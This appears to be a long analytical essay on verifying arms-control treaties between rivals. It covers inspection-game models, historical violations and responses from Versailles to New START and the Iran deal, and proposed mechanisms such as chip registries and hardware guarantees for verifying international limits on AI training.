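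Gorbachev's arrival is a rival explanation, because he wanted a better relationship with the West and might have accepted inspections that his predecessors would have refused, however they were designed. But unless both sides cared about the trade-off, it is hard to explain the design of the device, or why verification remained in dispute until the last month of the talks, when the Americans were still trying to exclude some of their own sites.

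### What the cases can prove

Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed in period, weapons and type of state to see whether the theory applied broadly. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off could have caused a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

The 40 per cent measures the size of the arms races, not the effect of the trade-off on them. Most of the races had several causes, and Coe and Vaynman did not choose the cases at random. Internal documents can establish that officials feared exposure and that this shaped their proposals, but not that they would have signed without that fear.

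Governments also use verification as an excuse. According to SIPRI, President Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known Moscow was unlikely to accept. Cabinet papers and intelligence reports are therefore better evidence than public statements. The Iraqi and British cases are stronger than the Soviet one partly because more of those papers are available.

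The theory is also hard to test because it depends on how severe officials believed the trade-off to be, and researchers can judge this only from what officials said and did. If researchers take a failed negotiation as a sign of a severe trade-off and a successful one as a sign of a mild one, no outcome could disprove the theory. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by pointing to physical differences that existed before the talks began, such as those between a battleship and an aircraft factory.

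Domestic politics may also explain some outcomes. *Ratification Premium* compares the SALT treaties signed by Nixon and Carter and argues that doves have to offer more than hawks to win support for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. That may explain why hawks object, but not why a Republican president can win them over more easily.

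The model also assumes that an agreement would save both sides something, so it does not apply to the 1950s as Evangelista describes them, when Washington preferred to have no agreement.

### Random checks and the cheating that remains

Coe and Vaynman treat the chance of detection as fixed once B has decided how open to be. In practice, inspectors also choose when and where to look, and a cheater tries to predict their choices. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes models in which an inspector checks whether a state is keeping an obligation it may want to violate. The aim is to find a pattern of inspection that makes the state comply.

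*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. Checking everyone would waste money because every passenger would pay, but if inspectors checked nobody, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, they check at random with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and passengers dodge the fare with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare were €3, the fine €60 and the cost of a check €1.50, inspectors would check 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent would travel without paying. Some dodging always remains, because inspectors would have no reason to keep checking if everyone paid.

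In Avenhaus's simplest arms control model, inspection costs nothing and never raises false alarms. A state complies if the chance of detection is greater than *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is what it gains by cheating undetected and *l* is what it loses if caught. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, it must exceed only 10 per cent.

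Some cheating returns when inspections can raise false alarms that hurt both sides. An inspector who expects compliance would then prefer not to inspect, and the inspected state could exploit this by cheating. But Avenhaus finds that the inspector can still secure full compliance by announcing a credible inspection standard in advance and always applying it. The standard has to allow a certain rate of false alarms, because a test that avoided them all would miss too many violations. A treaty that fixes inspection schedules in advance could help make this commitment credible, which is one advantage over leaving each inspection to a government's discretion.

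### Paradoxes of better verification

Better technology may lead to fewer inspections, which Wittman (1989) calls a paradox of information in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*. A simple inspection game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 1 point by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, so that cheating stops being worthwhile once the overall chance of being caught reaches 20 per cent. The inspector needs to inspect 40 per cent of the time if an inspection finds half of all violations, but only 25 per cent of the time if it finds 80 per cent of them.

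Cheating also becomes rarer. If each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1 points and catching a violation raises it by 4, the state cheats about 5 per cent of the time with the old equipment and 3 per cent with the new. A critic might mistake the fall in inspections for a loss of vigilance, even though deterrence has improved.

Better verification systems can also produce evidence that is harder to interpret. American officials used to want verification that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* shows why clear evidence may be the wrong test of a system. When a reliable system reports something suspicious, there is good reason to believe the report. But the system also deters cheating, which is a reason to doubt that the other side has cheated.

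Suppose an old system catches half of violations, raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the rival is complying, and deters so poorly that the rival cheats 30 per cent of the time. An alarm then means a 68 per cent chance of a violation. Suppose a new system catches 90 per cent, raises false alarms half as often, and reduces cheating to 3 per cent. An alarm now means only a 36 per cent chance of a violation. Officials would find the new system's alarms more confusing and argue about them more, even though it catches a larger share of violations, raises fewer false alarms and deters more cheating.

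Inspections can also deter cheating by making it less worthwhile. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts this effect separately from the chance of detection. A state that fears a visit may have to use small, scattered workshops instead of an efficient factory. If hiding doubled the cost of an attempt in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.4 points, the chance of detection needed would fall from 54 to 31 per cent, provided the inspections exposed no other secrets. A right to visit a few suspicious sites at short notice could therefore provide much of the deterrence of continuous access while showing inspectors much less.

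## How treaties with hostile states fared, and what followed violations

Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 what should happen after a violation is detected, and both sides of the arms control debate still quote his question. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of being caught deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

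Iklé described two kinds of military response to a violation, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. The victim can restore the position it would have had without the treaty by building the weapons it gave up, or it can build enough to leave the violator worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé thought restoration was a weak deterrent because a cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

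Iklé underrated how well restoration can deter a cheater that values the treaty. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a victim that resumes arming only restores the position without a treaty, but the cheater then loses 2 points in every later period. Restoration does not deter a state that would be almost as content with no treaty, and Iklé was right that such a state would need a heavier penalty.

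### Why governments leave violations unanswered

Evidence that convinces an intelligence agency may not convince anyone else. Iklé said it had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. It failed to persuade other governments, and Roberts writes that many allies concluded they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in penalties. American officials now allege that China carried out a secret nuclear test explosion in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Outsiders will find the allegation hard to judge because a very small underground explosion leaves little trace.

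A government that is sure of a violation may still have other priorities. Iklé expected the injured party to protect "long-term policies which seem more promising" than a response to one evasion. He also doubted that world opinion would stay angry for long. When a treaty has many members, a violation may not threaten most of them. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, took little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

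Officials may also overlook a breach to save the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, quote the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who defend this restraint and warn that retaliation can set off a long series of reprisals more harmful than a minor violation.

Matching a violation is also slow and expensive. Iklé wrote that to deter violations, a state must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. A country that closed its production lines after signing may need years to reopen them, while the violator keeps its lead.

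### Germany after the Versailles Treaty

The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas. Allied inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of Germany's heavy weapons, but German officers hid some arms and kept a general staff under another name. From the mid-1920s they also trained pilots and tank crews at secret bases in the Soviet Union.

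The Allies knew about some of this. Inspectors reported obstruction and hidden weapons, and in December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's dealings with Moscow. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later. They had recently settled Germany's western borders at Locarno and welcomed it into the League of Nations, and they did not want to spoil the reconciliation. Iklé later described this kind of calculation.

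In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was bringing back conscription. Britain, France and Italy condemned him, but in June Britain signed the naval agreement that let Germany build far more ships than Versailles allowed. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, and France did not expel them.

Secret training helped Germany begin rearming, but Germany built most of its new forces after 1933, when other governments could see what was happening. When Hitler took office, fourteen years after the Treaty of Versailles, the army was still close to its legal size. The limit had therefore worked fairly well despite the cheating, and Germany later gained an advantage mostly because other governments responded slowly to open rearmament.

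Versailles is an imperfect guide to other treaties because the victors imposed it, and Germans of nearly every party resented it. It also complicates the claim that governments under the rule of law keep the limits they sign. Germany was a parliamentary democracy when it cheated in the 1920s, and its ministers knew about much of the cheating and helped pay for it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

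The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the convention, and hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

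In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, so the dispute continued for more than a decade. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons programme much larger than Western governments had suspected.

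Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev mostly in private, because they also wanted his help ending the Cold War and completing other treaties. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed with the two governments on visits to suspicious sites. The visits ended within a few years and never included Russia's main military laboratories. In recent annual reports, the US State Department has accused Russia of still having an offensive programme.

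The Soviet programme is the sceptics' best historical case, since a hostile state signed a complete ban, broke it on a huge scale, and no one could prove it for about seventeen years. It is weaker evidence that the treaty harmed the United States. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because he thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. Without the convention, the United States would probably still not have built them, and the Soviet Union probably still would have. The treaty's main harm may have been false reassurance, which could have led Western governments to neglect vaccines and other defences.

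### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed each superpower to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide missile defences. In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

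The Reagan administration complained about the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for handling complaints, and publicly accused Moscow of a violation in 1984. It stayed in the treaty but later made clear that the United States would not conclude START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Gorbachev wanted, while the radar remained. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site. Two years later it agreed to demolish the radar, and Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted that it had broken the treaty.

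Earlier arguments about this case depended on how much advantage Moscow kept during the dispute. It kept very little, because the radar never went into operation. Critics can fairly object that correcting the violation took six years and a change of Soviet leadership, even though the radar was visible by satellite. But the United States found it long before it could have mattered, and could withhold something the Soviet government wanted.

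### The INF Treaty from destruction to collapse

By June 1991 the superpowers had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Both countries allowed inspections that had once seemed too intrusive to accept. Inspectors watched the missiles being cut up, crushed or burned, and they continued to visit former missile bases and monitor a factory in each country until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

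Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the treaty prohibited. American intelligence officials explained in 2018 how Russia had tried to disguise the tests. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia used a fixed launcher to fly the missile well beyond 500 kilometres, then a mobile launcher to fly the same missile less than 500 kilometres. Each test might look legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

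The tests began in the late 2000s. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and announced the violation in July 2014, but for several years it did not publicly identify the missile, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and later said the missile's range was legal. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing missile-defence launchers in eastern Europe that could fire cruise missiles. Russia deployed the missile despite American diplomacy and penalties on Russian companies. President Trump suspended American participation in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

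The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty did not bring Russia back into compliance, though it freed the United States to build similar missiles. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles where the United States had not, but Western governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia's 9M729 missile was already in service. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the offer.

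If Russia gained a military advantage, it was partly because the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. But any gain has to be weighed against the much larger number of Soviet missiles that the treaty eliminated. Russia could also reach many of the same European targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not ban.

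### New START's suspension and expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). On some visits, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do.

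Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had led to Western sanctions and travel restrictions. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections. The next month, President Putin suspended Russian participation but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. Dodge calls the suspension illegal because the treaty did not provide for it. The United States responded in proportion by withholding its data and notifications while keeping to the limits.

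This did not bring inspections back. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure, partly because inspections had stopped. A small excess would have made no difference to the United States, which had 1,550 deployed warheads of its own. Both governments therefore seem to have kept roughly to the main limits for nearly six years without inspections, though satellites could confirm this much better for launchers than for warheads.

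New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but Trump declined and said he wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

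China has little reason to accept equal limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no timetable and did not mention negotiating a reductions treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since February.

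### American exits from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal

The United States left the ABM Treaty legally in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. Russia had been complying, apart from the long-settled matter of the radar. As Dodge says, the exit did not cause an immediate arms race, but Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never taken effect, so Russia might have abandoned it anyway. The Moscow Treaty, which the two countries had signed shortly before the exit, also cut deployed warheads but had fewer provisions for monitoring than START I, Outlook India notes. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as an answer to American missile defences. Some of that work probably had other motives, but it is hard to argue that the exit had no effect on Russian weapons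 over those sixteen years.

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the level useful for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits openly. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

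Iklé had foreseen that a violator could exploit weaknesses in international organisations, and the deal's "snapback" procedure solved this problem. If a party notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as permanent members normally can for an accused state.

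In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback itself, but most of the Council replied that the country had given up that right by leaving the deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Russia and China tried and failed to delay the sanctions, which returned at the end of September. Both countries declared the move invalid and said they would not enforce the sanctions. Iran, which had already restricted inspections after the bombing, did not go back to the old limits. In 2026 the United States fought a war with Iran, during which attacks repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, according to the Associated Press.

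Snapback worked as designed, and sanctions returned even though two permanent members of the Security Council opposed them. It did not restore compliance, because Iran had already lost most of the deal's economic benefits in 2018. A threat to withdraw a reward works only while the other side is receiving the reward. Egel and Vaynman point to an earlier, more successful use of the same principle. Before the deal, the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran for violating the NPT and promised to lift them if it complied, and no state had to leave the treaty.

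Exits also weaken deterrence in treaties that survive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection and response in each period is enough to deter cheating. If the rival expects a 10 per cent chance each period that its partner will leave, the chance needed rises to 23 per cent, because the rival has less future cooperation to lose. Leaving might still be worthwhile if the treaty is bad enough, but a government should take the weaker deterrence into account when it decides.

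### Inspections, responses and lasting advantage

| Agreement | How others could check | Violation | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty | Inspectors until 1927 | Secret training and weapons, then open rearmament | Protests and a naval agreement | Germany threw off the limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | Very large secret Soviet programme | Private pressure after 1989 | Russia admitted it but kept military laboratories closed |
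| ABM Treaty | Satellites | One radar in the wrong place | Complaints and a refusal to conclude START | Moscow demolished the radar |
| INF Treaty | Inspectors until 2001, then outside intelligence | One type of missile | Diplomacy, sanctions and withdrawal | Russia kept the missile |
| New START | Inspectors until 2020, then outside intelligence | Refusal of inspections | The United States withheld its own data | The treaty expired in 2026 |
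| Iran deal | International inspectors | Open excess enrichment after the American exit | Sanctions and bombing | Iran did not return to the limits |

States violated the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, much more seriously than the treaties with modern inspections. No major breach of the central limits became known while inspectors were working under the INF Treaty or New START, or in Iran before the United States left the nuclear deal. Germany cheated after the First World War while inspectors were in the country, but it had not freely accepted them, and its officials obstructed them.

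Inspections probably prevent some cheating, but this pattern across half a dozen treaties cannot show how much. A government that plans to comply has less reason to refuse inspectors, so the inspected treaties might have had fewer violations even without inspections. The INF inspections also took place mostly when relations between Washington and Moscow were at their friendliest. They covered places listed in the treaty, so they might have missed a new missile made elsewhere.

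The type of response mattered less than whether the violator wanted something from the victim. Gorbachev wanted START and better relations, so Washington could make the radar an obstacle to both. Hitler wanted to overturn the settlement that the treaty protected, and by 2014 Russia seems to have wanted the missile more than the INF Treaty. Protests had little effect on either. The United States also had little effect when it withheld its own New START data in response to Russia's withholding, as Russia was by then at war with a country the United States was arming.

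No secret violation in these cases was enough by itself to give the violator a decisive advantage before others could act. Germany came closest, and other governments could see most of its rearmament. The Soviet biological programme was dangerous, but it did not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. This finding fits Nitze's standard that violations be detected in time to respond, but it may not hold for weapons that become decisive within a year.

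### Why high compliance proves little

States mostly keep their treaties, and some scholars conclude from this that penalties hardly matter. Downs and colleagues call this group the managerial school. Its members attribute most violations to vague rules, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and recommend consultation and technical help instead of punishment.

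Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to sign, so they can avoid violations by agreeing only to what they already meant to do. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. She hears few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse much less, and few in a rival district that has kept its budget, so she concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

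A treaty's "depth" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A model of tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two countries in the model would each charge a 100 per cent tariff. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Longer threats support deeper cuts, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating as cuts deepen.

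By this measure, the SALT agreements were shallow. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building no more, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985. Broad compliance with such limits is weak evidence that treaties restrain anyone. The Soviet Union still broke parts of SALT II, which suggests that even shallow treaties can have inconvenient rules.

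The theory predicts more cheating on ambitious treaties that lack penalties. Downs and colleagues cite as an example the Washington naval treaty, which they consider the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit.

The INF Treaty, START and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe were also deep. START cut missile warheads and bomber weapons by about 40 per cent. None of the three had strong penalties, but Downs and colleagues argue that their success is not good evidence against the theory, because the Soviet political system changed so much that its earlier behaviour no longer shows what would have happened without the treaties. Events since 1996 support their caution. Russia broke the INF Treaty and left the treaty on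 conventional forces in 2023, and START's successor has expired. The limits were signed in a friendly period and did not survive the return of hostility, but they lasted long enough for both sides to destroy thousands of weapons.

Selection also affects the sceptics' evidence. A violated treaty may still have produced better results than no treaty, as the size of the German army in 1933 suggests. Sceptics who list violations need to compare each one with what the violator would have built without signing.

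### Testing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Almost every country belongs to the NPT, which allows a statistical comparison that half a dozen bilateral treaties do not. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But many members never wanted nuclear weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

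A simple comparison of members and non-members can make a treaty look effective when it has no effect. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 countries would never seek nuclear weapons, while each of the other 20 has a 7 per cent chance of seeking them in any year. All 80 join a treaty, as do 10 of the other 20, and the treaty changes no country's behaviour. Members would then seek weapons at a rate of about 0.8 per cent a year and non-members at 7 per cent. A researcher who compared the two rates would wrongly credit the treaty with preventing almost nine-tenths of proliferation.

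The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in a 2016 study, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty and similar other characteristics. In the matched sample, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. If those chances stayed constant for ten years, about 50 per cent of non-members would pursue them at some point, compared with 11 per cent of members.

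The matching can only use characteristics researchers can observe. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, and one that has privately given up the idea may join the treaty for that reason. Two countries that look alike could therefore differ in whether they want nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle whether the treaty itself reduced proliferation. Countries did not join at random, secret programmes have uncertain dates, and few states have built the bomb. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

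Even if the estimate is right, the NPT differs from a treaty between two great powers. Most members are weaker than the states that want to enforce it, and they receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The result supports the view that inspections and penalties can restrain states that are tempted to cheat, but it does not show that two equally powerful states could restrain each other.

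### What each side can claim

The record of violations and responses does not show that the United States would have been safer without the agreements. Sceptics can say that hostile states have signed limits they intended to break, that the Soviet biological programme went unproven for well over a decade, that accusations alone seldom brought a determined violator back into compliance, and that a response becomes less likely when it would endanger some other policy. To show that the United States would have been safer, they would also have to explain what else would have limited Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 or Iranian enrichment in 2015.

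Supporters of agreements can cite weapons destroyed in front of inspectors, the Krasnoyarsk radar that Moscow demolished, and the limits that Iran kept until the United States left the nuclear deal. High compliance in general does not prove that treaties work, and supporters have few examples of a penalty that forced a great power to change its policy. Krasnoyarsk is the clearest success, but the violation was visible from space, the radar was years from being useful, and Moscow wanted another agreement.

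## Whether limits on AI can be verified between rivals

American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked, whereas a country that broke an AI agreement would be running software inside a building and might benefit within months. Dodge and Hochberg write that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary, partly because companies keep their models secret. This is true of some limits on AI but not others, because an agreement could limit chips, large training runs, what models can do, or what people do with them, and each of these leaves different evidence.

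### What each kind of limit leaves to observe

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Large data centres are also conspicuous. One with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building.

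Training runs are harder to see because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, which engineers call inference, and the building looks the same from outside. The differences are inside, in how the chips use electricity, the data they exchange and the operator's records.

Verifying a limit on what models can do, such as a ban on models that could help terrorists design a virus, would require testing the models themselves. The testers would need to know that the developer had given them the right model and did not have a more dangerous one elsewhere. A model is a file, so the developer could keep a copy anywhere.

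Rules on how AI is used may leave inspectors nothing to observe. One example is the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions. An inspector who examined a missile battery could not tell whether its software would wait for an officer's approval in a war, because its owner could change that setting in seconds.

Coe and Vaynman's nuclear comparison applies to AI. Large data centres resemble enrichment plants, while model properties and military uses are more like bomb-making, which inspectors can check only by seeing many other things too.

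### Who would check, and what they would learn

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how rival governments could locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm the results of tests on models. They assume a government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

To locate chips, each government would declare its data centres, and international inspectors would visit, count a random sample of the chips and install cameras to check that no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start a chip registry within a year. The visits would reveal how much computing power a country has and would bring foreigners into sensitive buildings. Chips could instead prove their location by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world, which might reveal only the general area. But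 each chip would need a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a capable state.

To show that it had not done a large training run, an operator would keep a record of its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun parts of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted. This would expose the operator's code to the centre, and Scher and Thiergart think such code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. They call the trusted centre "a tall order" and prefer to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group might contain 128 chips, which could exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions in text but could not easily join thousands of others in a training run. Inspectors would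 check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. The limit would interfere with some legitimate work, such as producing video, and might stop working if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

Rivals could test models in a sealed part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. Current chips may not be secure enough for this. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even with secure chips, a government could verify a test result without knowing whether the model was safe.

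*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification. These are meant to check only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would leave universities and small companies alone. Governments would need to confirm that operators had described their declared work accurately and that no large undeclared work was taking place.

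| Layer | What it would reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what the chips did | A state may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | The best versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Separate trusted computers must analyse the results |
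| Whistleblower programmes | What staff are willing to report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between their accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages pick up | Other countries may not believe the findings |

The technical layers would process sensitive data in ways meant to hide it from the other side. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

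Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so that one could catch what another missed. But a single precaution might defeat several of them. For example, a state that used a small, loyal team would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If whistleblowing and interviews always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 51 per cent.

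### Guarantees built into hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a second, simpler processor that sits beside an AI chip and can report or restrict what the chip does. The chip and processor share an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm, for example, that the chip was not used in a forbidden training run, without revealing what it was used for instead. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could develop one version in one or two years, and that manufacturers would need about another year to produce it in quantity and fit it to existing chips.

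Both countries would need to believe that nobody had built a secret way past the guarantee. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that many people suspect America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If that failed, each side could make its own processor, and the device would work only when both processors agreed. One side could also make the protective enclosures for the other side's chips. But it should not make the other side's processors, because it might include a way to switch off its rival's chips.

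Factories would need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a compromised one if 1,000 had been compromised. By the same formula, they would almost certainly find one if 10,000 had been compromised, but would have only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 had. Sampling could therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, because a cheater would need to compromise many devices. It would offer little protection against the theft of a finished model, which might require only one.

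*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals still depend on tools that are not ready for this purpose, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the existing ways to check a computation, all of which have drawbacks. Sealed areas inside chips are fast but require trust in the manufacturer. Replaying saved stages of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence. Cryptographic proofs require no trust in the hardware but take a lot of computation.

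Some equipment may avoid the problem of who makes the trusted processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps that record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a fingerprint, and any substituted data would fail to match it. The data would be examined in a secure facility that keeps its contents private. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but they would not show that no secret work had taken place.

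### Following a training cap from declaration to detection

A cap on training limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations, so the loosest is a thousand times the strictest.

Each country would begin by declaring its data centres, chips and large training runs. A government could lie, but its declaration would give inspectors specific claims to check.

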